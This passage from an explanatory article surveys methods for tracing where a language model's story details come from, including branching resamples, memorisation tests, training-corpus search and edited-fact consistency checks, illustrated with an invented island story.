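The researchers suggest that models without hidden reasoning may decide what to say as they go. A person who said "Billy woke up in a hole" when they meant "hotel" would correct the slip, whereas a model might carry on with a story about a hole. Forks at brackets make an early, firm plan unlikely, but a model could still form a new, shorter-lived plan as soon as "hole" was in the text, and that plan could shape the next few sentences.

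*Forking Fast*, a follow-up by Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), examined how much of the unevenness in these curves comes from having too few samples. It used two models with 8 billion weights each and 100 multiple-choice questions, with 200 continuations for each branch and as many as 1,000 for a few questions. With more samples, the curves became smooth except at the sharp forks. The disagreement between independent batches shrank almost exactly in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size, as the standard-error formula predicts. If the boat goes from 30 to 36 in 100 between neighbouring sentences, the change therefore needs no explanation beyond sampling noise.

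Sharp forks are also easy to miss if the cuts are too far apart. With 30 samples for each branch, the error near forks rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the team branched every 16 tokens instead of every 4. Many sentences are longer than 16 tokens, so cutting a story only between sentences may show which sentence matters but not which word. To save computation, one can start with whole sentences and add finer cuts only where the count jumps.

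Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that it is still uncertain whether these regularities hold for open-ended text. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) applied branching to one free-form sentence, "The nurse and his boyfriend tied the knot", with 20 continuations at each position. A model scored the continuations on four features, including whether the nurse was a man and whether the couple was gay. The size of a fork was the change in the generating model's typical output after one more token. Scoring several features would suit the island story too, because the place may be settled long before the gift. But with only 20 continuations, the estimated frequency of a feature that occurs half the time has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

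### Twenty questions without an object

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, imagine a user who asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it some questions and then gives up. The chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. When the user regenerates that response, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits just as well. A player who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one every time.

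This is the branching test with the cut just before the final answer. Shanahan and colleagues describe the possible objects as existing in "superposition", meaning a distribution over everything consistent with the conversation so far. Each reply rules some objects out. Shanahan and colleagues do not claim that the model explicitly represents these objects. Their demonstration shows that the answer can change, but they give no counts, so it does not show how often.

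*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the game into a web application for students and compares it with a "surprise" version described by the physicist John Wheeler. In Wheeler's game, the players don't agree on an object beforehand, and each answer only has to fit the earlier ones.

The island story could mislead the tester in a similar way. Suppose sentence 5 reads, "I have already decided what to give my neighbour's daughter." The tester cuts the story there, generates 100 branches, and gets 27 boats, 24 telescopes, 18 sets of house keys and various other gifts (these numbers are also invented). The narrator has already decided on a gift in every branch, but nothing in the model had fixed the gift when it wrote that sentence.

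### What hidden reasoning changes

Baldelli and colleagues measured commitment with a stricter version of this test. After four turns of Hangman, they copied the conversation into separate branches. In one, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked about five candidate words that fit the letters so far, including the revealed word. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest.

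Four open models passed in 2% to 12% of games when the researchers deleted the models' reasoning after each turn, and in 82% to 98% when they kept it in the prefix. Standard memory systems, which store and retrieve facts from the conversation, did not help in Hangman, where pass rates were 0% to 14%.

Keeping the reasoning did not always work. In a second game, where the models played a patient with an undisclosed illness, three of the four improved considerably, but Qwen3 32B went only from 12% to 16%. Keeping the reasoning helps only if the model writes its choice down and uses it later.

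In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) ran twenty questions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B, and required each model to record its selected object in a separate field at every turn. They then copied the game into branches and asked about a different object in each. Under neutral instructions, no model denied all the objects in any game.

They interpret the answers as revealing an internal commitment, but the object was already in the text they copied into every branch. Their measure is also lenient, because a model that said yes to every candidate would have scored perfectly. The result fits the simpler conclusion that models can stick to a choice they have written down.

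The number games of Kocakir and Ugurdag show how long it can take to notice that a model has not settled on a number. Until the first contradiction, ChatGPT's replies narrowed the possible numbers about as fast as those of a simulated host that had actually chosen a number. When the experimenters finally asked for the number, ChatGPT gave a number in four of the five games, and each number contradicted at least four of its earlier replies. In the fifth game, it said it had forgotten.

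Their simulations also help to interpret a game without contradictions. By the fifth turn, a host that ignored its earlier answers had contradicted itself in 79% of games, while one that took account of them on 95% of turns had done so in only 12%. Sentences in a story constrain one another much less tightly than these scores do, so contradictions in stories should be rarer still.

For the island story, the tester should use a model whose reasoning is readable, and run one set of branches with the reasoning kept and another with it deleted. Suppose the reasoning contains the line "end with the boat going to the girl next door". When branching from sentence 6, the boat returns in 93 of 100 branches with the reasoning and in 30 of 100 without it (invented counts). The 63-point difference is the effect of the plan written out in the reasoning. Someone who could not see the reasoning might wrongly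 attribute the boat's return in all 93 branches to the visible sentences.

Fresh runs would not reveal this plan, because each one produces new reasoning, in which the model may choose a telescope or a house key instead. The boat could therefore still appear in only 4 stories out of 100.

### When every run produces the same story

The fresh runs could instead have repeated many of the same details. For example, 80 of 100 stories might contain the boat, the neighbour's daughter might have the same name in most of them, and stories from other companies' models might also be set on islands.

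*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of sameness in responses to open-ended requests. The researchers collected 50 responses to each of 100 requests from each of 25 models at temperature 1. To compare the responses, they used another model to convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A similarity score near 1 means that two texts are very close in content and wording.

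The average similarity between responses from the same model to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Most responses to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

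*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the similarity scores exaggerate the effect. The original study used pairs of responses to unrelated requests as its baseline, and these score between 0.1 and 0.2. But two answers to the same request share a topic and format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues compared responses from the original study that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas.

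Some of the effect remained after this comparison. Among all pairs of answers to the same request, 61% had a similarity score above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Direct counts of ideas also show heavy repetition. Of 750 new metaphors from 15 more recent models, 80.5% used the river, as did 90.2% of those from 43 models in the original collection. For the island story, too, counting boats is better than relying on an overall similarity score.

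Neither study shows that models repeat themselves more than people do. People have long compared time to a river, and they might choose that metaphor just as often. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers but didn't use them as a baseline because they suspected that models had written most of them. Responses about time were also among the least varied of the twelve topics the team tried.

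The wording of the request also matters. When the prompt told the model to avoid clichés or to differ from what most models would write, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the researchers could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase. If the boat disappears when the tester asks for "an ordinary day when you are old" instead of "your life in twenty years", the original wording was part of the reason it kept appearing.

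### A stored template or a peaked distribution

At least two explanations for recurring details predict the same counts. One model might recall a particular short story in 80% of runs and take the island, the gift of a boat and the colour blue from it. Another might have no such source but have learned from thousands of texts that imagined futures tend to be coastal. If it chooses an island with a probability of 95%, then the gift of a boat with 93%, then blue with 91%, all three will appear together in about 80% of runs.

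Both models will produce about 80 blue boats in 100 stories, and more runs will only make that estimate more precise. The details should tend to appear or disappear together in the first model's stories, while the second model should sometimes include the island without the boat. This difference is only a hint, because ordinary associations also link details. For example, any model is unlikely to put a boat in a story set in a desert.

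Agreement between models is just as ambiguous. Two models may agree because they learned the same novel, absorbed the same common associations, or trained on text that another model wrote. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open and list memorisation among the possibilities. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that even word-for-word matches should be expected when few answers are likely. People asked to complete "as busy as a" will often give the same answer without copying each other.

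A low sampling temperature can also make details recur. If a boat appears in 80 of 100 stories at a temperature of 0.2, the model's underlying distribution may be much less peaked than if a boat appears in 80 of 100 at a temperature of 1. To tell whether a recurring detail comes from a particular source or a general tendency, the tester has to search the training text for it.

### Plans that become firmer as the text grows

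A model's apparent planning may also change while it writes. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, propose that models do plan whole responses but keep revising them, particularly near the beginning. Their account uses Bayes' rule:

P(response | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | response) × P(response)

The last term, the prior, is how likely a response is for this kind of task in general. The term before it, the likelihood, measures how well the response accounts for the prompt. People write prompts differently than models do, so a model is at first uncertain which responses fit and relies heavily on its prior. As the model adds its own text, the context becomes more familiar, and the plan shifts towards the request and then settles. A plan read from the first few sentences would therefore predict the ending badly, even if the model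 had been planning from the start.

The researchers first tested this with a random-generation task. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B guessed the heights of random British adults, 60 guesses in a row, from 69 different starting values. The researchers then fitted regressions to predict later guesses from earlier hidden states. The predictions were much worse for guesses further ahead. At a fixed distance of eight tokens, or about three guesses, the predictions improved as the sequence went on. Hidden states eventually accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's later guesses and almost all of it in Qwen's.

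This may reflect plans becoming more fixed, but the sequences may also have become more repetitive. The models ran at temperature zero, where they can easily fall into a pattern, and the study had no text-only baseline to show how well the earlier guesses alone would predict the later ones. The regressions also had thousands of inputs per sequence and only 69 sequences, which makes a close fit easier to obtain.

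In the second task, each model received 64 numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and had to continue the list. The researchers then gave each model only the 64 numbers it had generated and asked it to continue again. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the real samples and 9.4 after its own. The account predicts this kind of early bias, followed by a correction.

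Results were less consistent in the other conditions. When the true average was −30, Llama's first number was further off after its own samples than after the real ones. Qwen's first numbers did not differ significantly between the two kinds of context at any of the seven averages tested.

Yan and colleagues did not test free text, which they call a major limitation. To test it by branching, a person could rewrite the first six sentences of the island story with the same facts, and the tester could branch from both versions. If the account holds for stories, endings that follow the model's own sentences should agree with one another more than endings that follow the person's. The test would need more than one pair of openings, because the person might have left out a word, such as "harbour", that made the boat likely.

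## Tracing details to training text, the conversation or saved user data

Repeated runs cannot show whether a recurring boat comes from one particular text, so the tester has to look for the text. The tester can sensibly start with what the model read just before writing, which is short enough to check completely and can be tested by deleting parts and repeating the request. Saved notes about the user come next, then any documents the application fetched. The training data come last because they are vast and the tester usually cannot change them.

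### The conversation and the system prompt

The tester searches every message and the system prompt for "boat", then for words that might have suggested one, such as "sailing" or "harbour". A match shows that those words were in the model's input. To find out whether they affected the output, the tester deletes them and runs the request again.

Suppose the user mentioned, forty messages earlier, selling a blue dinghy. In this invented example, the narrator gives away a boat in 62 of 100 stories when that remark is in the conversation and in 5 of 100 when it is removed. The difference of 57 percentage points has a standard error of about 5, so the remark accounts for most of the stories in which the narrator gives away a boat. If the rate had stayed at 62 of 100 without the remark, the match would have been a coincidence.

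A model can use text from much earlier in its input. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tested two Llama 3.1 models by giving them all of Agatha Christie's novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* and asking which of two 50-word passages came first. The models were right at least 70% of the time when the passages were far apart but did worse when they were close together, much like people who had recently read the book. Shuffling the novel in blocks of four sentences made no significant difference, so the models did not need to follow the plot. They relied on a single attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier tokens, to recover each passage's approximate position.

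So a remark from tens of thousands of words earlier could still explain the boat. But a tester who wants to know whether the user or the model mentioned boats first should search the transcript rather than ask the model.

### Saved notes and fetched documents

If an assistant has a memory feature, the application picks out saved notes that seem relevant and adds them to the prefix. Finding "owns a blue boat" among the saved notes therefore proves only that the application could have added that note. A log of the full prefix shows whether the note reached the model, and a rerun without the note shows whether it affected the output.

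Many of these systems look for notes that resemble the request in meaning. "Describe my life in twenty years" doesn't resemble a remark about a dinghy, so such a system can easily miss the remark. In *Thinking Ahead*, Chopra, Chintalapudi and colleagues (2026) built a system that imagines possible futures to find notes like this. They call the method prospection-guided retrieval, after psychologists' word for thinking about the future. The research on memory and imagination described earlier inspired their work.

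A language model writes a short tree of steps that might follow from the user's request, and the system runs a separate search for each step, fetching up to five sufficiently similar notes. The model then rewrites the steps using those notes, and the system searches again. It stops when a round finds fewer than five new notes, or after ten rounds. In one example, a user asks whether to pre-order a computer game. The imagined steps include checking the price against a budget, and the fetched notes include one about money locked away for a trip in March.

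Chopra and colleagues tested the method on 535 requests from 50 simulated users. Each request depended on three to five stored facts that did not resemble it. On average, the system found 72.3% of the necessary facts, while the best of three existing memory systems found 25.6%. This comparison overstates what the imagined futures contribute, because a plain search using only the user's request found 58%. The full system also fetched about 35 notes per request, compared with 20 for the plain search, and fetching more notes would by itself find more of the right ones.

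In a system of this kind, which retrieves saved notes by design, stored memory partly explains the boat. Suppose one of a user's saved notes mentions summers in the Hebrides and another mentions a blue boat that belonged to the user's father. The system imagines where the user might retire and fetches the note about the Hebrides. In the next round it imagines getting around on an island and fetches the note about the boat. Sentence 12 draws on a real record, but the system found that record only because it had already imagined an island. Deleting either note might remove the boat. The system did this imagining in text that a log can preserve, so it isn't evidence either way about whether the model simulates anything in its hidden states.

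The tester can delete web pages and uploaded files from the prefix in the same way. With web pages, the tester should also read the search query. If the model searched for "blue wooden boats" and then found a page about one, the page may have supplied details such as the type of wood, but the boat was already in the query.

### A memoir checked against the life it describes

A story about a user can sound as if it draws on the user's records even when the model has never seen them. Renze (2026), in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, measured how often this happened in a book about the author's life. In 2025 Renze used ChatGPT models to draft 366 first-person entries, one for each day of the year, most built around a remembered scene. According to the surviving logs, the models received a template, a quotation for each day and two sample entries containing personal facts, but not Renze's records.

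An AI auditor later compared the central scene of each entry with Renze's two memoirs, published writing, talks and other records. It excluded the entries themselves and the backups of the ChatGPT conversations, since a text cannot corroborate itself. The auditor gave each scene one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The record supports the specific scene | 12 |
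| Weak | The setting or person is real, but the scene is invented | 227 |
| Unverified | Nothing in the record connects to the scene | 108 |
| Contradicted | The entry makes a claim that the record shows to be false | 19 |

Renze counts a day as failing verification unless the record supports its scene. By this definition, 354 of the 366 days failed, or 96.7%. Many real events leave no record, so a scene that failed may still be true. The record contradicted the scene on 5.2% of the days.

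Renze had lived on a sailboat in Mexico, and in some of the contradicted entries the narrator prepares to sail to New Zealand, crosses oceans and takes the wheel of a leaking boat. Several entries also include invented children. A repeated detail is therefore no more likely to be true, even in a story about a real person.

A language model assigned the verdicts, and Renze personally ruled on only four points, so two more AI raters each checked a sample of 60 days. They agreed with the original audit 95% and 98% of the time on whether a scene was verified, though such high agreement is easy to reach when almost every scene fails. They agreed less often on the exact verdict, in 63% and 82% of cases, largely because the instructions never defined what counts as a real setting.

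Renze also repeated the drafting with newer models for 60 of the days. Given the same inputs as in 2025, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 120 entries between them, and none passed. When GPT-5.4 also received excerpts from Renze's records and an instruction not to invent events, only 10 of 60 entries passed. The raters in this test saw only short excerpts chosen by keyword, so they may have missed support elsewhere in the records. The audit also covers only one person's life.

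Records can confirm the facts a story starts from, but not what someone will do in twenty years. If the user does spend summers in the Hebrides and the boat is invented, sentence 12 belongs with the weak scenes, which were the largest group in the audit. The correct location shows that the model had some information about the user or guessed well, but it doesn't show where the boat came from.

### Searching an open training corpus

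If deleting text from the prefix makes no difference, the boat must come from what the model learned in training. A few developers publish their training data, and researchers have built tools to search it. Infini-gram keeps a sorted index of every position in a corpus, so it can count any exact string among trillions of tokens almost instantly. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, uses the same kind of index to check a whole answer from one of the institute's OLMo models. It highlights long stretches that match the training data word for word and shows the documents that contain them.

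Both tools look for exact wording, so they would miss a story in which a fisherman leaves "the little skiff, painted the colour of the sky" to the girl next door, though a model might well have taken the plot from it. They also treat straight and curly apostrophes as different characters, so a researcher counting a phrase such as "I don't have feelings" has to search for both versions.

Suppose a search of the training corpus finds "blue boat" 41,000 times, "gave the blue boat to" 12 times and the whole of sentence 12 never (invented counts). The model therefore did not copy the whole sentence from this corpus. The 41,000 matches show only that blue boats are common in it. The 12 matches are possible sources, but they prove only that the phrase was there to learn from. For one of them to be the source, the model must also have memorised the surrounding passage, and that memory must have contributed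 to this story.

### Why a matching phrase is not enough

A good model can write a common phrase without having memorised any particular text that contains it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares training text with similar text that the model cannot have seen. Under its definition, a model has memorised a passage verbatim if it gives the exact words a higher probability than general predictability can explain. Near-verbatim memorisation extends this to versions that differ slightly. One experiment allowed up to five of 50 tokens to be changed, added or removed.

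The researchers took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from articles dated after its training cutoff. The model read 50 tokens of each passage and continued it, always taking the most likely token. It reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, which it could not have memorised. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore just good prediction. With 50 tokens to reproduce, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so long matches are much better evidence of memorisation than short ones such as "gave the blue boat to", which is only about five tokens.

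The comparison also works for a single suspected source. Suppose the search leads to a novel in which an islander gives a blue boat to a neighbour's daughter. The tester gives the model the 50 tokens before the scene and calculates the probability of the next 50. This probability is the passage's score. The tester then scores N comparable passages from novels published after the cutoff and calculates:

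p = (1 + number of control passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If none of 199 control passages scores as high as the novel, p = 1/200 = 0.005. If the controls are a fair match, a novel the model had never seen would score this high only once in 200 times. The tester can conclude that the model memorised the passage, or a close copy of it. This doesn't show that the model used the passage in the island story, whose prompt contained none of the novel's text.

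A model may also memorise a text but almost never reproduce it. Cooper and colleagues compared books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors. Based on this comparison, the model had memorised passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but almost nothing of a third book, *Killer Instinct*. Many of the memorised passages were extremely unlikely to be generated. For one with a probability of 10⁻²¹, a tester would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. At a thousand attempts a second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Even when supplying the text just before each passage, a tester making up to 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to recover only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. A model could therefore write a hundred island stories without a recognisable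 quotation and still have memorised an island novel.

### Removing one document from training

The most direct way to test a source is to train the model again without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, built a measure on this idea. Let A be the training procedure, S a random part of the training data, and M a measure of how well the trained model predicts a text. The counterfactual memorisation of document x is:

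mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x is in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x is not in S]

E is the average over many random choices of S and many training runs. In their experiments, M is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly given the true text up to that point. If models predict 70% of a document's tokens correctly after training on it and 45% without training on it, the document's score is 0.25.

Common phrases score low on this measure because a model that has not seen one copy has still seen others. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the distinction between episodic and semantic memory. They want to measure what a model keeps from one particular document, not general knowledge such as the fact that Paris is in France.

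Comparing one model trained with a document and one trained without it would be too noisy, because training involves chance. The researchers instead trained 400 small models for each of three collections of text, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. This let them calculate a score for every document from the same 400 models. Text in capitals, tables and other unusual material scored highest. One announcement entirely in capitals scored 0.65, while a templated report on stock options scored 0.036. Among documents with near-duplicates, those with more copies tended to score lower.

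To trace a story, we need the effect of document x on another text, y. The formula changes only in what the models have to predict:

infl(x ⇒ y) = E[M(A(S), y) | x is in S] − E[M(A(S), y) | x is not in S]

For news articles that none of the models had trained on, the strongest influences came from nearly identical articles. Two websites' versions of the same report about Pope Benedict XVI, for example, had an influence score of 0.12. Below 0.02, the researchers saw no clear connection between documents. When they applied the measure to 24,576 articles written by Grover, an older language model for news, the highest influences were only about half as large. They covered only part of Grover's training data, so they may have missed some sources. Even so, the Grover test is closer to the island story than tests that prompt a model with half a page of a book, and it showed less sign of individual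 sources.

The tester could let M be the share of stories in which the narrator gives away a boat. If this happens in 34% of stories from models trained with the novel and 31% from models trained without it (invented figures), the novel adds three percentage points. A low figure could be misleading if the web has many copies and plot summaries of the novel, so the tester should leave out the novel and all of these together. Training hundreds of large models to trace one boat isn't feasible. Researchers can do it with small models, but those models' stories may have different sources.

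Estimates of how much language models memorise vary partly because these procedures differ. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences, each an average for particular models, data and methods. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews research which found that memorisation increases with the size of the model and with how often a text appears in the training data. So if a famous novel and an obscure one contain the same scene, the famous one is a more plausible source for the boat.

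### Where the human narrator comes from

At the start of the island story, the user asked a language model about its own life, and it answered as a person with a home and neighbours. That odd answer may be easier to trace than the boat. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, followed models through training and searched the text they learned from to investigate how they come to describe themselves.

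Šekrst studied two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. Pythia learned from the Pile, a collection of text that predates the spread of chatbot transcripts, while OLMo 2's training data include such transcripts. Šekrst examined 66 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Of these, 34 came from a Pythia model with 410 million weights and 32 from an OLMo 2 model with about a billion. All were saved during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to continue ordinary text. The study also covered the three later stages that turned OLMo 2 into an assistant. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on example conversations. The second, preference optimisation, trains it towards answers that were marked as better. The third is the released version, which had some further training.

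At each point, Šekrst gave the model items from a fixed set of 40. Some measured the probability of particular words or sentences. Others were questions about the model's inner life, framed in five ways, such as directly or as part of a story about a chatbot. The assistant versions also answered open requests. In total, the models wrote about 90,000 continuations. Šekrst then counted relevant phrases in four corpora: the Pile, Dolma (which stood in for OLMo 2's pretraining data), the example conversations and the preference data.

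Before the later training, the models rarely wrote about themselves as AI. Pythia did so in 62 of 42,500 continuations, and inspection showed that all 62 were accidental. The OLMo 2 base model, which has had only pretraining, did so more often, but 74% of the cases were continuations of the story about a chatbot. It could write such a character without taking on the role when someone asked it a question.

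The table shows what changed in OLMo 2. The middle column gives the probability of "feelings" after "As an AI language model, I don't have", compared with five other possible words.

| Stage | Continuations that refer to the writer as an AI | Probability of "feelings" | "Yes" to direct questions about inner life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.8% | 0.1% | 30.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 31.1% | 24.6% | 25.2% |
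| After preference optimisation | 33.5% | 23.1% | 12.4% |
| Released assistant | 33.8% | 21.3% | 8.0% |

The large change in self-description came with supervised fine-tuning, and claims to an inner life fell most with preference optimisation. The corpora fit this sequence. "As an AI language model" never appears in the Pile and appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, but 2,664 times per billion in the example conversations. In OLMo 2, the probability of "feelings" stayed low through four trillion tokens of pretraining and rose after fine-tuning on about 0.65 billion, although Šekrst had expected the model to pick up "As an AI language model" from the chatbot transcripts in its pretraining data.

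The new self-description also depended on the format. The released assistant referred to itself as an AI in 33.8% of continuations when the text included the markers that chat applications put around each turn of a conversation. That fell to 5.2% when it received plain text, as the base model had.

The result closest to the island story came from asking the released assistant to write a diary entry as itself. In 24 of 25 cases it described a human life, with a narrator who walked by a river, woke to birdsong or jogged through a park. When asked for a fictional AI's diary, it included AI themes in 12 of 25 entries, so it could write that way but did not by default. When asked directly whether it was conscious, it said no in 23 of 25 answers. It seems to have learned to present itself as an AI when answering questions about what it is, but not when writing a diary.

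Šekrst accepts the simple explanation that the model learned to write the diaries from human ones. The study did not trace the river or the birdsong to any particular diary, so this isn't a case of stored memory as defined here. The model probably learned a general way of writing from human diaries. The island narrator could have the same origin, since most accounts of "my life" are written by people, many of whom have neighbours.

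With 25 entries, the 95% range for the share of human diaries runs from about 80% to 99%. The models are also tiny by current standards. Šekrst did not test a commercial assistant, which would have much more training in how to present itself and might describe twenty years of software updates instead. The study is mainly about when a model's statements about itself count as evidence, which depends on whether "I" refers to the model and on what caused the statement.

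### When every part has a source

A story can be new even if a tester can trace every part of it. The island might come from a travel blog, the gift from a children's book and the neighbour's daughter from a soap opera. In the psychologists' recombination procedure, the researchers knew the sources in advance. A tester who starts with a finished story has to search for them, and trillions of tokens of training text will contain a possible source for almost any detail.

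Control stories can show how strong the evidence from such a match is. Suppose the tester collects 100 stories that people wrote after the model's training cutoff, picks three details from each, and searches the corpus for a document that contains all three. Suppose also that the search succeeds for 70 of the stories, although their writers may never have seen those documents. Finding a document with an island, a blue boat and a neighbour's daughter would then be weak evidence of a source. It would be stronger evidence if the search had succeeded for only one control story.

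The details also have to be unusual in combination. Islands and boats occur together so often that finding both in a document is almost no evidence that the story drew on it. If the story and a novel both had a blue boat called *Second Opinion*, given away on the day the ferry service closed, the match would be hard to dismiss as coincidence, and the tester would have good reason to try the memorisation test on the novel.

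Recombination is consistent with more than one of the explanations defined earlier. A model could retrieve three memorised passages and join them, in which case each part would come from stored memory but the combination would not. It could also have learned from thousands of texts that old people in stories give treasured things to the young, without storing any of the texts. Removing the suspected source should remove its part of the story in the first case and have little effect in the second.

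### When the training data are closed

Most companies do not publish their training data, so the tester can search only the web and open collections. A failed search is weak evidence that no source exists, because the model may have learned from a licensed archive, a deleted web page or text that the company produced itself. Even Šekrst had to use Dolma instead of OLMo 2's exact pretraining mixture.

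Even if a detail appears on a web page, the model may never have trained on that page. Dates can help rule out a source. A novel published after the training cutoff cannot have supplied the boat unless the model received its text through a web search or another part of the prefix. But a new book may quote older text. When Cooper and colleagues used *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a recent *Hunger Games* novel, as text that Llama had not seen, they had to remove its quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

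If a company lets users see token probabilities, a tester can still run the memorisation test on a suspected novel. A high enough score shows that the model trained on the passage or a close copy. A low score doesn't rule this out, because the test limits false positives but not false negatives, and a different prompt might reveal memorisation that this one missed.

A tester with a complete log of the prefix can rule out the conversation, the saved notes and the fetched documents as sources. If the model is closed, the tester can't search its training data, and can at most find evidence against word-for-word copying from a well-known text. The boat might still come from a short story on a blog that disappeared in 2014, and only the company that trained the model could check whether it does.

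## Changing facts and outlines to see whether the consequences follow

A tester who can't search the training data can still run the edited-fact test. The tester changes one early fact in the story, keeps the rest of the prefix the same, and checks which later events change. If a model derives later events from a representation of the situation, moving the narrator inland should remove the boat but leave the neighbour's family unchanged.

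For the island story, the tester writes two versions of sentence 2, one placing the narrator on a small island and the other in a small desert town. The model then writes sentences 3 to 12 afresh from each version. The tester removes the old sentences because the boat shed in sentence 9 would make a boat likely wherever the narrator lived. If the model doesn't accept partly written answers, the tester can name the place in the request instead.

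Newly generated stories differ by chance even without an edit, so the tester needs many of each kind. The table gives invented counts for six details, which the tester chose in advance, from 100 island stories and 100 desert stories.

| Detail | Depends on the sea? | Island | Desert | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The narrator gives away a boat | Yes | 14 | 1 | Correct change |
| Someone takes a ferry | Yes | 58 | 0 | Correct change |
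| The narrator checks the tides | Yes | 22 | 19 | Missed change |
| The neighbour has a daughter | No | 41 | 44 | Rightly the same |
| The narrator has bad knees | No | 27 | 25 | Rightly the same |
| The narrator is widowed | No | 12 | 35 | Needless change |

A simple score combines the results:

score = C / (C + M) − N / (N + U)

C is the number of correct changes, M the number of missed changes, N the number of needless changes, and U the number of details that rightly stayed the same. Here the score is 2/3 − 1/3 ≈ 0.33. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that changes every detail or none scores 0. Six details are too few for a dependable score, so a real test should use dozens.

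The counts can also separate parts of the same event. Suppose the narrator gives something treasured to a younger person in 33 of the island stories and 31 of the desert stories. Then the boat depends on the setting but the act of giving does not, and the giving may come from a stock ending that the model uses in any setting.

If the boat appeared as often in the desert stories as in the island stories, the tester should read the desert stories before counting this as evidence against simulation. A retired sailor might keep a boat in a desert garage, and a story that explains why the boat is there fits the changed setting.

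### Edits that common associations do not cover

The boat's disappearance from the desert stories is only weak evidence of simulation. Texts about deserts rarely mention boats, so a model that had learned only which words go together would drop the boat too. Association might also explain the extra widowed narrators, if desert towns in fiction tend to be lonely places. The tester therefore needs edits for which association and simulation predict different stories.

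The tester could also combine facts in unusual ways, such as leaving the narrator on the island but adding that the sea around it dried up in 2039. The word "island" still makes boats likely to appear in the story, but a boat is now useless. If the narrator gives one away in 13 of 100 stories, about as often as before, the model is probably following the association between islands and boats. If the count falls to 2, the model has taken the missing water into account.

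Long chains of consequences are harder because the model has to supply the steps in between. Suppose the opening establishes that the school will close if the ferry stops running, and that the neighbours will leave if the school closes. The tester then makes the ferry company go bankrupt in 2040. By 2046 the neighbour's daughter should be gone, so the narrator can't hand her a boat in person. The opening has to state these rules because in most stories a ferry company's bankruptcy could lead to many different outcomes.

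Word associations help a model least when the tester changes a quantity. Suppose the story takes place in 2046 and the neighbour's daughter was born in the year the narrator arrived. If the narrator arrived in 2035, the daughter is 11 and could learn to sail. If the tester changes the year to 2044, she is 2. The number 2044 is no more closely linked to boats than 2035 is, so a model has to calculate her age to detect that the gift no longer makes sense. The tester can also change an amount of money. If the narrator saves 200 euros a month for twenty years, the total is 48,000 euros before interest, enough to buy a boat that costs 30,000. At 100 euros a month the total is 24,000, and the narrator needs a loan or a cheaper boat.

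### Contradictions in long stories

Tests of long stories show how consistent models keep such facts when no one edits them. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words from 2,000 prompts. Another model, o4-mini, searched each story for passages that contradicted each other and had to quote both. The researchers divided the number of contradictions by the length of the story, because longer stories offer more chances for contradictions.

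GPT-5 with reasoning had the lowest rate, 0.113 contradictions per 10,000 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.305, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.520 and the weakest models had more than 3. Most errors concerned factual details, such as names and quantities, or time and plot logic. In two Qwen models examined more closely, contradictions tended to occur where the model was less certain of the next token. We would expect this if sampling an unlikely token sometimes puts a wrong fact into the story.

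These rates count only what o4-mini noticed, so the true ones may be higher. Even so, a tester who waited for contradictions in short stories would rarely find one. At GPT-5's rate, there would be about one for every 440 stories of 200 words. A story without contradictions may also contain few facts that could conflict. Editing a fact or the outline creates a consequence that the tester can check in every story.

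### Plots that a program can check

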